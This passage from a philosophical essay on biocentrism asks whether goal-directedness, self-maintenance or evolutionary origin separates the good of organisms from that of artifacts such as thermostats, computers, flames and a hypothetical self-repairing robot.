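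The thermostat and the plant are both goal-directed in a sense that concerns what things do. This sense suits Basl and Sandler's purposes much better than the one they define by selection. Rosenblueth and colleagues concluded that the broad classes of behaviour are the same in machines and living organisms, even if some narrower ones are not. They observed that no machine could yet write a Sanskrit–Mandarin dictionary and that no organism rolls on wheels, though the first example is now dated. This way of talking has become ordinary, and the philosopher Tugby notes that the spread of devices such as heat-seeking missiles and thermostats made it natural to ascribe goals to them as well as to falcons and kidneys.

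The same paper gives less support to the claim about internal organisation. It describes organisms and machines as deeply different once structure is considered as well as behaviour. Its examples are differences in material and energy use, which seem unlikely to affect whether a thing has a good of its own. But because the paper's method leaves out structure, the similarity it reports cannot rule out a structural difference that matters.

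### The ball in the bowl

A biocentrist who accepts that having a good of one's own depends on goal-directed behaviour would want an exact account of such behaviour, preferably one that plants satisfy and thermostats don't. But the accounts philosophers developed after the Second World War tend to be too broad, since even things much simpler than thermostats satisfy them.

Gerd Sommerhoff and R. B. Braithwaite in the early 1950s, and later Ernest Nagel, wrote about goal-directedness in both organisms and machines. On Nagel's account, a goal-directed system is *persistent*, meaning that it adjusts when something pushes it off course, and *plastic*, meaning that it can reach the same end by different routes or from different starting points. His example was the water in human blood. If a person drinks a lot or sweats heavily, the kidneys adjust how fast they remove water and the muscles adjust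 how fast they release it, which keeps the concentration close to 90 per cent. A thermostat has both marks too, because it warms the room to 20 °C from 12 or from 17, with the window open or shut, provided the boiler is powerful enough.

A ball released anywhere on the side of a bowl also ends up at the bottom, and it rolls back if nudged. Yet hardly anyone believes that the ball is trying to get there. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem, since a great many physical systems settle into a steady state in the same way. Nagel himself admitted that if they all counted as goal-directed, the term would no longer distinguish anything.

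Bedau argues that a system can have a goal even if nobody takes an interest in the state it tends towards, because there are surely undiscovered living things whose goals interest no one. He adds that caring very much whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl doesn't give the marble a goal. Requiring such an interest wouldn't work for a biocentrist anyway, because an oak's goals would then depend on us.

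Nagel's solution was to require that some of the variables in the system be independent of one another. He didn't say clearly which, and Bedau works through the possibilities:

- Perhaps at least two independent variables must govern the system. That excludes the ball and a simple pendulum, but not a pendulum hanging from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. Most real pendulums would pass as well.
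- Perhaps two independent forces must restore the system to its goal, as the kidneys and muscles both do. But a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it has gravity and magnetism to bring it back.
- Perhaps the two restoring forces must also be coordinated. This gets rid of the magnet, but it gets rid of the kidneys and muscles too, because each responds only to the water in the blood and not to the other.
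- Perhaps the restoring forces must be independent of whatever disturbs the system. In that case most real examples fail, since the whole point of such a system is that it matches its corrections to the disturbances.

Nagel's last suggestion was to ignore any match that the system itself brings about. If an engineer disconnects the governor that controls a steam engine's speed, the engine can run at any speed whatever the position of the governor's arms. The match between speed and arm position therefore came from how the parts were connected, not from a law of nature. Bedau replies that the same is true of the ball, which no longer rolls back if someone smashes the bowl.

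He concludes that the approach fails because it tries to describe goal-directedness without mentioning value. If he is right, biocentrists have a worse problem than the ball. They wanted to argue from the plant's goals to the plant's good. If we need to know what is good before we can tell which systems have goals, then the plant's goal-directedness is no longer an independent reason to think it has a good, although the two claims might still support each other in some larger theory.

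Mayr's own account excluded the ball in a different way. He said that a process is goal-directed if an evolved program, typically a genetic one, guides it towards an end point. Nagel objected that the knee-jerk reflex is programmed in this way but has no goal. He also thought Mayr couldn't consistently exclude merely automatic processes while including the workings of a clock, as Mayr wanted to. So even this account, with its emphasis on evolution, seems to have allowed that a machine could be goal-directed.

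Okasha points out that Mayr and Nagel both assumed that they already knew which things are goal-directed, apart from a few hard cases, and that an account had to fit this list. He doubts whether they were entitled to assume that the list picks out a real kind in nature. Perhaps people project goals onto whatever reminds them of their own behaviour. If so, neither the plant's goals nor the thermostat's could ground a good independent of human attitudes, and comparing the two would give us no reason to believe that artifacts have a good of their own.

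### A part that does the regulating

I don't think the ball is a lasting problem, because there are more promising ways to exclude it than Nagel's. In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, Heylighen (2022) interprets a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor. An attractor is a state, or a pattern of states, that a system tends to reach from many starting points. A system is far from equilibrium if it needs a continuing supply of energy to stay as it is. This excludes a ball at the bottom of a bowl, which needs no such supply. But a room kept at 20 °C with snow outside does need one, just as a living plant does.

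Another way is to ask whether any part of the system has the job of correcting the rest. González de Prado and Saborido (2023), in *Biological Purposes Beyond Natural Selection*, restrict the word "regulation" to systems with a specialised mechanism for modulating their other mechanisms. One of their examples is the pancreas, which releases insulin to lower blood sugar when it rises and glucagon to raise it when it falls. Another is the bacterium *E. coli*, which can only swim in a straight line or tumble, and a tumble leaves it facing in a random direction. When its receptors detect that a nutrient is getting scarcer, a set of proteins makes it tumble, and when the nutrient is getting more plentiful, it keeps swimming straight. It usually ends up where the food is. A ball in a bowl has nothing corresponding to those proteins. This also explains why the steam engine seemed different from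 the ball. An engine without its governor still runs, but nothing controls its speed, whereas taking away the ball's bowl does not remove a controller.

González de Prado and Saborido argue that such mechanisms give organisms purposes. They start from the etiological account, on which a selection process fixes a thing's ends, and add that selection needn't involve reproduction, as when an employer selects job candidates. The process only has to promote some things and inhibit others because of their effects. The bacterium's proteins do this with its movements, prolonging those that lead towards food and cutting short the rest. So the purpose of the movements is to reach food, and this depends on what is happening in the bacterium now, whatever its ancestors did.

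Two difficulties remain for the biocentrist. One is that a thermostat is also a specialised mechanism for controlling something else. González de Prado and Saborido would exclude it because they require the rest of the system to sustain the regulating part. The bacterium's metabolism keeps its proteins supplied, whereas a boiler does nothing to maintain its thermostat. The bacterium therefore differs from the heating system in maintaining itself rather than in having regulation, and the importance of self-maintenance needs a separate argument.

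The other difficulty is that having purposes may not give an organism a good of its own. A movement that brings the bacterium to food is successful, and success is a kind of goodness, but González de Prado and Saborido insist that it is only *attributive* goodness, which means being good as a thing of a certain sort, such as a goalkeeper. A murder can be successful as a murder, but that does not make it desirable. Similarly, calling a movement good as food-seeking does not show that it did the bacterium any good. They also imagine bacteria whose receptors respond to a new substance that does not benefit them. On this account, bacteria that swam towards it would be achieving a purpose, although not one that natural selection had given them. The earlier example of the lamp over the plankton raised the same doubt.

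### Fans, viruses and self-repair

Under the heading "static vs dynamic", Basl and Sandler discuss a version of Goodpaster and Kantor's idea. Organisms respond to disturbances, try to repair themselves, and metabolise. Perhaps a thing's ends can give it a good only if it is dynamic in this way. Basl and Sandler make two replies.

The first is that many artifacts are dynamic too. A computer doesn't metabolise, but it depends on electricity from outside. Its fan speeds up when the processor gets hot. It detects viruses, quarantines infected files, and helps prevent hardware failures. They conclude that requiring a thing to be dynamic would exclude some artifacts but not computers, phones, cars and thermostats.

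The computer is a better example than the thermostat because it regulates its own condition, a reason they don't give. Its fan controls its temperature, and if the fan stops, the computer may be ruined. A thermostat regulates the temperature of a room, which can fall to 5 °C without harming the thermostat. One might argue that this is why a thermostat's failures don't harm it, and that a plant is different because it regulates the water in its own leaves. But if regulating its own condition is what gives a thing a good, there is at least some case for saying that a computer has one too.

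The comparison is weaker for repair. Removing a virus restores a computer's files, but no ordinary computer grows a new fan, whereas an oak grows new wood, bark and leaves. Basl and Sandler speak of computers attempting to "preserve and repair themselves", and it is fair to answer that computers do a lot of preserving but little repairing. This refutes the claim that artifacts have these features to the same extent as organisms, but not the claim that they have them.

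Their second reply is that responsiveness and self-repair are products of evolution. If these abilities had brought no advantage, living things might have evolved without them. Such living things would still be organisms, they suggest, so the only remaining difference between organisms and artifacts is metabolism, which they suspect is just another name for life.

I find this reply much less convincing than the one about computers. I doubt that anything could live for long without responding to something, but even if it could, a biocentrist who thinks responsiveness matters can say that such organisms would have no good of their own. She would have to give up the claim that every possible living thing has a good of its own, but she could still hold that every actual one does. The fact that a kind of thing might have lacked a feature is little evidence about whether the feature matters in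 those that have it. For example, animals might perhaps have evolved without feeling if it had brought no advantage, but nobody would infer that feeling is irrelevant to the good of actual dogs and cats.

The reply is a problem for the view that life itself is what matters and that self-repair is only a sign of life. If something can be alive without repairing itself, then self-repair can't explain why all living things matter.

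### More persistence, or more goals

Computers are worse than oaks at repairing themselves, so a biocentrist might look for the relevant difference in the degree to which a thing has these features. The biologist Dan McShea has tried to measure degrees of goal-directedness. Nahas and Sachs report in *What's at Stake in the Debate over Naturalizing Teleology?* that he measures persistence by how much more likely than chance a thing is to move towards its goal after a disturbance, and plasticity by how its path lengthens as it starts from further away. Both measures apply equally to organisms and artifacts.

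Measures of goal-directedness won't separate all organisms from all artifacts. A homing torpedo travels towards a ship far more directly than *E. coli* travels towards sugar, because the bacterium tumbles randomly along the way. A good thermostat corrects a cold room more reliably than a houseplant corrects a shortage of water. If a high enough score on such a measure gave a thing a good of its own, the torpedo would qualify before the bacterium did.

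Nahas and Sachs warn against drawing too much from this. McShea and his colleague Jong Gwan Lee wanted a research tool, and set aside the question of which systems really have goals. If the tool can't distinguish an organism from an artifact, that doesn't show they are the same in this respect, just as a model that treats cows as round doesn't show that cows are round. So the measurements don't prove Basl and Sandler right. They do show that a bacterium is no more persistent or plastic than a torpedo, so any difference between them must lie elsewhere.

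Recent work in biology has not settled whether goal-directedness distinguishes organisms from artifacts. Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024) argue in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* that even the most basic life processes are an activity of the organism itself, and that there is no life without agency. To use agency to separate organisms from artifacts, a biocentrist needs the converse, that there is no agency without life. In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) look for what active agents have in common regardless of their material or origin, and they include engineered systems and hybrids of organism and machine. If they find it, goal-directedness will be a poor way to distinguish living things from everything else.

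A more interesting suggestion is that organisms have many goals that they must reconcile, whereas the thermostat has only one. The plant's pores let water out, but they also let in the carbon dioxide from which it makes sugar. On a hot, dry afternoon, closing them saves water but slows sugar production. It also makes the leaf hotter, because less water evaporates to cool it.

This would help with the question of who benefits. Closing the pores is a success for the plant's water supply but a failure for its sugar supply. To say whether the plant as a whole is doing well, we have to consider both, so the idea of the plant's good has a use separate from the success of any one process. By contrast, once we have said that the room is at 20 °C, there is no further question about whether the thermostat is doing well.

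Watson (2023), in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, develops a related idea about how a whole can be more of an agent than its parts put together. He looks at how well a system resolves conflicts among its parts, including by forgoing a short-term gain. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, propose a test that helps show where one whole ends and another begins, which is to imagine moving an entity elsewhere in its normal surroundings. A heart that has come loose in the body soon fails unless a surgeon reconnects it, so any goal it seems to have belongs to the animal. A bacterium moved to another part of its pond carries on, and so does a whole colony of bees when it is moved.

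Bourrat and Barron apply their test only to biological systems, and only to find candidates for having goals. If we apply it to a thermostat, we get the same result as for the heart, because a thermostat taken off the wall controls nothing. This gives a biocentrist a reason, other than the thermostat's lifelessness, to deny that it has a good of its own. The same reason explains why roots lack one even though they are alive.

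Requiring a thing to integrate several goals won't exclude every artifact. A phone slows its processor when it gets hot or the battery runs low, trading speed against temperature and power. The control system of a large office building balances warmth, fresh air, damp and the electricity bill. Even a bacterium probably balances more than either of these, since it has to find food, grow and divide, and can switch from digesting one sugar to another. Organisms may well be more integrated than any machine built so far, but that gives us no reason to set the threshold for having a good just below the simplest bacterium. Basl and Sandler discuss an organism stripped down to the fewest genes it needs to survive, repair itself and reproduce. If having a good requires more integration than that organism has, some living things will lack one, and if it requires less, some elaborate machine may have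 one.

A difference of degree can still be important. Some men are bald even though there is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald. So a biocentrist can accept a blurred boundary between organisms and artifacts. She could also say that having a good of one's own comes in degrees, so that an oak has more of it than a bacterium, and a phone has only a trace. But most biocentrists want to deny that a phone has any good of its own.

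She does have to explain the standard by which a trade-off counts as good. Making less sugar to save water may be right for a plant on a dry afternoon, but only relative to some further end that both the water and the sugar serve. The obvious candidate for the plant is staying alive long enough to reproduce, and for the phone it is being useful to the person who carries it.

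## Does it matter that organisms maintain themselves?

Most of what a plant's parts do helps keep the plant alive, and the plant makes those parts, feeds them and often replaces them. A car's oil pump also helps keep the engine running, but the engine did not make the pump and cannot repair it. Some philosophers of biology think this difference explains why organisms have ends in their own right and machines do not. A biocentrist can hope that it also explains why organisms have a good of their own.

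### Kant's watch and Jonas's engine

Immanuel Kant drew the contrast in his *Critique of Judgment* of 1790. In a watch, one wheel moves another, but no wheel produces another. Gambarotto and Nahas (2022) note in *Teleology and the Organism* that Kant also says a watch does not produce other watches or repair itself after damage. A tree produces other trees, and it also produces itself by growing. Its parts also depend on one another. The tree makes its leaves, and the leaves help keep the tree alive, so a tree that repeatedly loses them all will die.

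Kant set two conditions for what he called a natural purpose. Its parts must be possible only through their relation to the whole, and they must produce one another. Only organisms meet both conditions. A watch meets the first, because the watchmaker had the whole watch in mind before he cut the wheels, but its parts do not produce one another.

Kant himself would not have accepted this as support for biocentrism, although it sounds like what the biocentrist is looking for. He thought that we have to study organisms as if someone had designed them, but that this only guides our research and doesn't tell us what organisms are really like. If a tree's purposes belong only to our way of thinking about it, they can't give the tree a good that is independent of us. A recent preprint, *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, traces his difficulty to the fact that he took his idea of purpose from artifacts like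 watches. This led him to assume that parts can work together for the sake of a whole only if an idea of the whole comes first. Present-day theorists who build on Kant drop that assumption and require only that the parts produce and sustain one another.

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in 1966 that metabolism gives an organism something at stake in everything it does. An engine burns fuel without incorporating it, whereas much of what an organism takes in becomes part of the organism. And unlike a stone, which goes on existing without doing anything, an organism has to keep exchanging matter with its surroundings or it dies. Biocentrists say much the same about plants. But having a stake in something is very close to having an interest in it, so this claim can't serve as a reason for believing that plants have interests. The plainer observation that an oak has to work in order to exist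 might serve as one.

### From autopoiesis to the organisational account

In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called living things *autopoietic*, or self-producing. They described how organisms maintain themselves without discussing whether anything is at stake for them. García-Valdecasas (2021) explains in *On the naturalisation of teleology* that an autopoietic system is a network of interdependent processes that form a single unit and continually produce the components that carry them out. Maturana and Varela's simplest example was the cell. Chemical reactions inside a cell make its membrane, and the membrane keeps the reacting molecules together.

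Maturana and Varela originally called self-maintaining systems "purposeless" and held that purposes exist only in observers' descriptions. Varela later changed his mind under Jonas's influence. His article with Andreas Weber, published in 2002 after Varela's death, argues that organisms do have purposes of their own. He had reached opposite conclusions from much the same account of the cell, which suggests that the account doesn't settle the question without further argument.

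Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) tried to supply that argument. Theirs is the best-known version of the *organisational account*, on which a part's function is its contribution to a system that maintains itself. It relies on three ideas:

- *Self-maintenance*: the system acts on its surroundings in ways that keep up at least some of the conditions it needs in order to exist.
- *Closure*: the dependence runs in a circle. Small-scale processes generate a larger pattern, and the pattern keeps those processes going, so the system would not exist without its own activity.
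- *Differentiation*: the system itself produces distinct parts, and these contribute to its upkeep in different ways.

The table applies each idea to a cell, a candle flame and a thermostat.

| | Cell | Candle flame | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-maintenance | Yes. It takes in food and uses it to renew its membrane and proteins. | Yes. Its heat vaporises wax and draws in fresh air. | No. It keeps the room warm, but would last just as well in a cold one. |
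| Closure | Yes. Reactions make the membrane, which holds the reacting molecules together. | Yes. Burning produces a hot flame, which keeps the wax burning. | No. Switching the boiler on and off does not produce or preserve the switch. |
| Differentiation | Yes. The membrane controls what gets in, and DNA is a template for proteins. | No. It contains many chemicals, but they all feed a single pattern. | No. Its sensor and switch do different jobs, but a factory made them. |

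Mossio and colleagues draw two conclusions from closure. One is that we can explain why something exists by pointing to its effects. A candle flame exists partly because it produces the heat that keeps the wax burning. In this sense even the flame has an end, or purpose. The other is that closure provides a norm. A self-maintaining system must behave in certain ways to keep existing, so the conditions of its existence are a standard for its activity.

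The organisational account gives a principled reason to treat the thermostat differently from an organism. On this account, a state is a system's goal because the system can't exist far from it. Correcting departures from a state isn't enough to make it a goal.

Mossio and colleagues require differentiation only for functions, which belong to parts. A heart has the function of pumping blood because circulating blood helps to maintain the body, the body maintains the heart, and the body has other parts that contribute in other ways. We can't pick out parts of a flame that contribute in different ways, so no part of it has a function. On their account, a car's oil pump has no function either, because the car neither produces nor maintains it.

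### Holm's definition of an interest

Mossio and colleagues were explaining functions, and Holm turned their account into one about interests. In 2012 he proposed that an organism that feels nothing has an interest in something if and only if that thing contributes to the organism's self-maintenance. Water is in an oak's interest because the oak uses it to maintain itself. Acid rain is against the oak's interest because it damages the leaves and roots that the oak uses to maintain itself.

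Holm compared his definition with Varner's view, on which an organism's interests depend on what natural selection shaped its parts to do. He claimed four advantages for his own. Two of them are that it covers organisms that no selection has shaped, such as a cell that chemists build from scratch, and that it is easier to apply, because we can find out what an organism needs by watching how it works now, without reconstructing the lives of its ancestors.

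A third advantage of Holm's definition is that it doesn't allow the parts of an organism to have ends that conflict with the good of the whole. Scientists have bred laboratory mice that carry a gene for cancer. They selected the gene because it causes cancer, so on an account based on selection, the gene is supposed to cause cancer, even though cancer is not in the mouse's interest. On Holm's definition, causing cancer isn't the gene's end, because it works against the mouse's self-maintenance. The definition also gives the right answer about plankton that follow a lamp towards a fish.

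The last claim, that organisms have interests in a sense that artifacts don't, needs more care. Self-maintenance requires a system to maintain only "at least some" of the conditions it needs to exist, and a computer's fan seems to maintain one. Holm could answer by appealing to closure. A computer switched off and left in a cupboard will still be there next year, so its existence doesn't depend on its activity. A flame that stops burning is gone, and an oak that stops working soon rots. This difference separates organisms from nearly all machines, though it has exceptions. Laboratories keep bacteria in liquid nitrogen, where their chemistry practically stops, and many start growing again after thawing. Holm can include these because he defines self-maintenance as an ability.

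His definition leaves out reproduction except where it helps the parent, which McShane thinks is an improvement. She imagines a plant that responds to drought by putting all its energy into seeds and then dies. Its parts have done what natural selection shaped them to do, but making the seeds looks more like a sacrifice than a benefit to the plant. On this view, Feinberg's gardener, who pinches off dead flowers before they set seed, may benefit the bush by saving the energy it would have spent on seeds.

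### What would be bad for a hurricane

Holm ends his 2012 paper with what he takes to be the main problem for his proposal. If self-maintenance is enough to give something ends, and having ends is enough to give it interests, then flames and hurricanes have interests in the same sense as flowers and butterflies. A hurricane takes up moisture from a warm sea. As the moist air rises, the moisture condenses and releases heat, which helps draw in more moist air below. On his proposal, cold water would be bad for a hurricane in the same way drought is bad for an oak.

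We could exclude the flame by requiring differentiation as well. Holm grants that this would work, since a flame does not produce a set of distinct parts that maintain one another. It would less clearly exclude a hurricane, whose central ring of rising air and inflowing surface winds contribute in different ways, although Mossio and colleagues group hurricanes with flames. But Holm prefers to accept that flames have interests. He says that when we try to explain ends and norms in scientific terms, we may find that they apply to things we didn't expect. And accepting that a flame has interests doesn't commit us to taking them into account when we decide what to do.

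Differentiation is arguably the wrong thing to require, though Holm doesn't argue this. Mossio and colleagues needed it to assign different functions to different parts, but we can ask whether going out is bad for a flame without assigning functions to its parts. If a storm began as a uniform whirl of air and gradually developed distinct regions, why should weakening become bad for it at that point? Without an answer, the requirement is as ad hoc as the exception for the bread of one village.

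Holm's position is therefore similar to Basl and Sandler's, since he accepts that flames have a good of their own and they accept that can openers do. Neither conclusion is easy to believe. People do at least say that dirty oil is bad for a car, but hardly anyone would say that a draught is bad for a flame, except to mean that it might blow the flame out.

His position has the clear advantage of avoiding Basl and Sandler's argument about cars, which depends on the premise that a selection process determines a thing's ends. Holm (2017), in *Teleology and biocentrism*, objects to their reliance on selection and examines whether an organisational account would give biocentrists a better answer to the problem of scope. If self-maintenance determines an oak's ends, we can say that drought is bad for the oak without having to say that lack of oil is bad for the car. But biocentrists then face another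 parallel argument, about flames.

### Panic attacks and billiard balls

Panic disorder is a further problem for anyone who still requires differentiation. Garson (2017) points out in *Against Organizational Functions* that the disorder maintains itself. Suppose a woman feels light-headed during a yoga pose, mistakes this for the start of a heart attack, and panics. Afterwards she watches more closely for odd sensations, so she notices more of them and has more to misinterpret. She also stops going to yoga, so she never discovers that the pose was harmless. Her watchfulness, her false beliefs and the attacks each help to maintain the disorder in a different way.

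Garson concludes that panic disorder is a differentiated self-maintaining system. But nobody thinks that panic attacks have the function of making people watchful, and psychologists describe the disorder as a dysfunction. Garson uses the example against the organisational account of functions, but it is at least as serious a problem for a similar account of interests. If differentiated self-maintenance gave something a good of its own, therapy would be bad for the disorder, and the woman's fear of yoga classes would be good for it.

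An organisational theorist could reply that only contributions to the survival of the whole organism count. Garson answers that this restriction defeats the purpose of the account, which its defenders mean to apply to other systems too, including ecosystems. A biocentrist needn't share that ambition. But if she says that only organisms count, she has to explain why, which self-maintenance was supposed to do.

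Rider (2024), in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, reports a better reply from later work by Mossio and others, who distinguish closure from a mere cycle. Billiard balls on a frictionless table could bounce off one another in a loop that never stops. The loop would sustain itself, but it wouldn't make or repair the balls. Fear and watchfulness reinforce each other in a similar way, but it is the woman's body that builds and feeds the nerve cells involved.

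This reply depends on a stricter idea of closure than the one in the 2009 paper. Corti (2023), in *Organizational normativity and teleology*, explains it with the example of enzymes. An enzyme speeds up a chemical reaction without being changed itself, which makes it a *constraint* on that reaction. The cell has to make its enzymes using other constraints, such as ribosomes, which assemble proteins. A system has closure in the stricter sense if its constraints depend on one another in this way and together maintain the system. A flame has only a single pattern, so it doesn't seem to qualify.

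Rider also cites the principle that a system lacks closure if it is only part of a larger system that has it. This principle excludes panic disorder, but it may exclude too much. Some biologists extend the theory to ecosystems, such as a bromeliad plant and the creatures that live in it, and treat closure there as a matter of degree. But if an ecosystem ever had full closure, its plants and animals would seem to lack it, and a biocentrist could hardly accept that they had lost their interests as a result.

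Rider defends the theory by arguing that critics are wrong to treat it as a definition. It is closer to a scientific model, so we should judge it by how well it guides research, such as experiments on how tumours form in breast tissue. A model can be useful even if it also fits some odd cases. That seems a fair answer for biologists, but it doesn't help the biocentrist much. She wants to know whether an oak has a good of its own and a storm doesn't, and a model can be very useful in research without showing that.

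### Where one organism ends

The trouble with ecosystems is part of a wider problem. If whatever helps a thing maintain itself is in its interest, we have to know where the thing begins and ends. That is often hard to determine for living things, though it is easy for a car.

A grove of aspens that looks like hundreds of trees may be a single root system with hundreds of trunks. The death of one trunk is bad for that trunk, if the trunk is an organism, but it might be good for the grove, because the neighbouring trunks get more light. McShane says that certain soils are bad for trees only because they are bad for rhizobia, bacteria that live among the roots and turn nitrogen from the air into a form that plants can use. We could describe the trees and bacteria as two systems that help each other or as one system with two kinds of parts, and what counts as *self*-maintenance depends on which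 description we choose.

Each living cell of an animal takes in food and renews its own membrane, so it seems to have interests by Holm's definition. But animals stay healthy partly because damaged cells destroy themselves, and if a cell has a good of its own, destroying itself does not serve that good.

A biocentrist could accept that cells, animals and groves all have interests, which sometimes conflict. This is consistent, but it means we would have to weigh the interests of an oak tree's billions of cells against the tree's own. Alternatively, she could say that only one kind of individual counts. If she defines an individual by shared genes, a rose cutting planted in another country belongs to the same individual as the original bush. If she defines it by shared metabolism, the bacteria living in a tree might be part of the tree. Whichever definition she chooses, she will have to explain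 why that boundary, and not another, determines what can be harmed.

This shows only that the account is unfinished, not that it is false. Varner also has to say which organism a part belongs to, and it is clear where a single bacterium ends. But the term "self-maintenance" makes it seem settled what counts as the self, when that question is still open.

### "Otherwise it would cease to exist"

Even with the boundaries settled, we need a reason to think that an organism is worse off when it fails to maintain itself. Mossio and colleagues say that a system must behave in certain ways because otherwise it would cease to exist. Corti denies that any norm follows from this. He gives the example of rain, which would not fall if the sun did not warm the water. We don't conclude that the sun ought to warm the water or that doing so is its function.

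The obvious reply is that the sun is outside the rain, whereas a cell's enzymes and membrane belong to the system they maintain. Corti answers that the causes then run in a circle but are still only causes. If the enzymes and membrane can't exist without each other, both will disappear when either fails, but it doesn't follow that either *ought* to succeed. He suggests that the inference may look convincing because we already think it is good that living things exist. Perhaps it is, but organisational theorists would have to argue for that separately.

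Corti is writing about what parts ought to do, and the biocentrist only wants to say what is good for the whole organism. Her argument has the same gap, however:

1. Without water, the oak cannot maintain itself and will die.
2. Therefore lack of water is bad for the oak.

The conclusion follows only if dying is bad for the oak. McShane is willing to assume this. She says that if anything is bad for living things, dying is, and that we can't test theories of welfare without taking some claims about welfare as fixed. A follower of Singer would reject the assumption, because Singer denies that anything is bad for an oak. Even readers who accept it are making an assumption specifically about living things, since nobody proposes to test theories of welfare by assuming that going out is bad for a flame.

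Someone who believes that dying is bad for the oak but that going out is not bad for the flame must be relying on some difference other than self-maintenance, because both maintain themselves in Holm's sense. Holm is at least consistent, because he treats the two alike. But he then needs the general principle that ceasing to exist is bad for anything that maintains itself, and people who find it absurd that a flame has interests will find that principle no easier to accept.

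Corti thinks organisational theorists might do better to stipulate a link between organisation and norms than to try to derive one. Biologists who need a standard for calling a heart defective could probably accept this. But it wouldn't help biocentrists much, because adopting a standard for our own purposes doesn't show that an oak is worse off when it fails to meet it.

### Things that others maintain

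On Holm's view, things that maintain themselves can be harmed, unlike things that only others maintain. McShane doesn't see why self-maintenance should make this difference. We don't say that only people who support themselves can suffer economic harm, or that people who rely on others emotionally are any harder to hurt. If anything, she says, ethicists tend to think that those who depend entirely on others have stronger interests because of it.

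Her examples are less damaging than they look. A newborn baby can't find its own food, but it digests milk, heals its scratches and grows its own bones. A bankrupt person still metabolises. Both maintain themselves in Holm's sense, which requires a system to keep up only some of the conditions of its existence.

A closer test would be an orchid that loses the ability to repair itself while a machine gradually takes over the work, molecule by molecule, until the plant contributes nothing to its own upkeep. Its leaves are still green and it still flowers. By Holm's definition, it no longer has any interests, so burning it would not be bad for it, although it would have been when the plant still repaired itself. Some people will accept this and say that the orchid had already died. Others will think that it makes no difference to the orchid what does the repairs. The example is so strange that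 neither reaction is strong evidence for or against the definition.

McShane's central point, which doesn't depend on examples, is that Holm needs to explain why this kind of causal independence should determine which things can be harmed. She adds that defenders of later accounts based on closure need to give the same kind of explanation, even if their accounts exclude everything that isn't alive, which some defenders doubt.

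The condition a mechanic keeps a car in depends on what its owner wants, but a wild oak's own activity determines the condition it maintains. Self-maintenance therefore partly explains why water benefits the whole oak and not just its roots, which talk of functions left open. We can use it to identify the whole organism, and the condition it maintains, without referring to anyone's plans.

But identifying the condition that a thing preserves doesn't show that the thing is better off in that condition. The woman's panic disorder also preserved itself, and it was supposed to lack a good of its own because it didn't make its own parts. We would still need to know why making its own parts means that a thing benefits from persisting.

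### Is self-maintenance only life under another name?

Basl and Sandler suspect that requiring metabolism is just another way of requiring life. This worry does not apply to self-maintenance in Holm's simple sense, because flames and hurricanes maintain themselves in that sense and are not alive. We can also check whether something maintains itself without first deciding whether it is alive. A biocentrist who appeals to self-maintenance is therefore not begging the question.

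But then she can't use self-maintenance to show that *only* living things have a good of their own. At most, it would show that all living things do. Biocentrism doesn't strictly require more, since it is a claim about living things and leaves open whether storms have a good of their own too. But most biocentrists wanted to distinguish the good of an oak from anything a non-living thing could have, and the simple version of self-maintenance doesn't support that distinction.

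Stricter versions do better. The later account of closure requires constraints that produce one another, while García-Valdecasas proposes a different condition. He argues that self-organising systems such as flames tend to use up energy as fast as possible, and so destroy the conditions they depend on. In an organism, he thinks, several such processes restrain one another, which lets the whole persist. He also objects that organisational accounts fail to identify a beneficiary, the individual for whose sake this work takes place. A biocentrist couldn't add "has a beneficiary" to her list of conditions, because she is trying to show that the oak can benefit. The point about restraint is more useful to her, since anyone can observe whether a system saves its fuel.

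As the conditions become stricter, they come closer to picking out only organisms, and Basl and Sandler's suspicion becomes more reasonable. If theorists kept adding conditions until only organisms were left, the result might describe life well without explaining why life matters. Rider says, however, that the conditions follow from the theory's main commitments and that its defenders did not add them chiefly to exclude awkward cases. The conditions may therefore be well motivated as biology. But to be relevant differences, they must also explain why it is bad for a thing to fail to reach its ends, and nobody designed them to do that.

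Suppose engineers build a robot that mines ore, makes its own spare parts, and makes parts for the machinery that produces those spares. It would seem to meet even the stricter conditions, without cells or DNA. Holm foresaw the objection that complex robots might one day maintain themselves. He replied that biocentrists are making an empirical claim when they say organisms have interests in a sense in which artifacts do not, and that this claim need not be true at all times. He thinks it is true of all the artifacts on which our intuitions rest. This is a good reply for artifacts like cars and can openers, but it also means that artifacts lack a good of their own only because of how people have built them so far.

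If a biocentrist accepts that the robot would have a good of its own, then she treats self-maintenance rather than life as what matters, and the charge of begging the question fails. If she denies it because the robot isn't alive, then she was using self-maintenance as a stand-in for life, and Basl and Sandler were right to be suspicious. But she might instead deny it because the robot's goal of keeping itself going would come from its engineers. *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* lists goals that originate inside organisms, such as staying alive, among the things that distinguish them from machines.

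## Does it matter where an entity's ends come from?

A robot that mined ore and made its own spare parts would keep itself going because engineers had built it to, whereas nobody built an oak to do anything. Some biocentrists think this is the difference that matters. Varner held that organisms get their functions from natural selection, and that only functions with this history can give a thing a good of its own. Taylor argued that machines get their goals from people, while an organism's goals are its own. Either view would explain why even a sophisticated car has no good of its own. But defenders of either view have to explain why a thing's history should affect what is good or bad for it now.

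### How the past can give a part its function

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Doctors find the sound useful, but hardly anyone would say that the heart is there to make it. In 1973 Larry Wright proposed an analysis of function that explains why. As McShane reports it, the function of X is Z when two things are true:

- X is there because it does Z.
- Z results from X's being there.

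Pumping blood meets both conditions. People have hearts because hearts that pumped blood helped earlier animals survive and reproduce. The thumping sound meets only one, because it results from the heart's being there but does not explain why people have hearts. Wright meant his analysis to cover artifacts too. A watch, for example, has a second hand because a designer thought it would make the seconds easier to read.

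This is the origin of the etiological account, which can explain malfunction because it appeals to history. A heart that can't pump is defective, which implies that it was supposed to pump. Holm describes the trouble that rival theories have with this. The philosopher Christopher Boorse suggested that a part's function is its statistically normal contribution to survival and reproduction. On his view, if most people suddenly went blind, eyes would no longer have the function of seeing, and a blind eye would not be failing at anything. On the etiological account, the blind eyes would all be malfunctioning, since people have eyes because sight helped their ancestors survive and reproduce.

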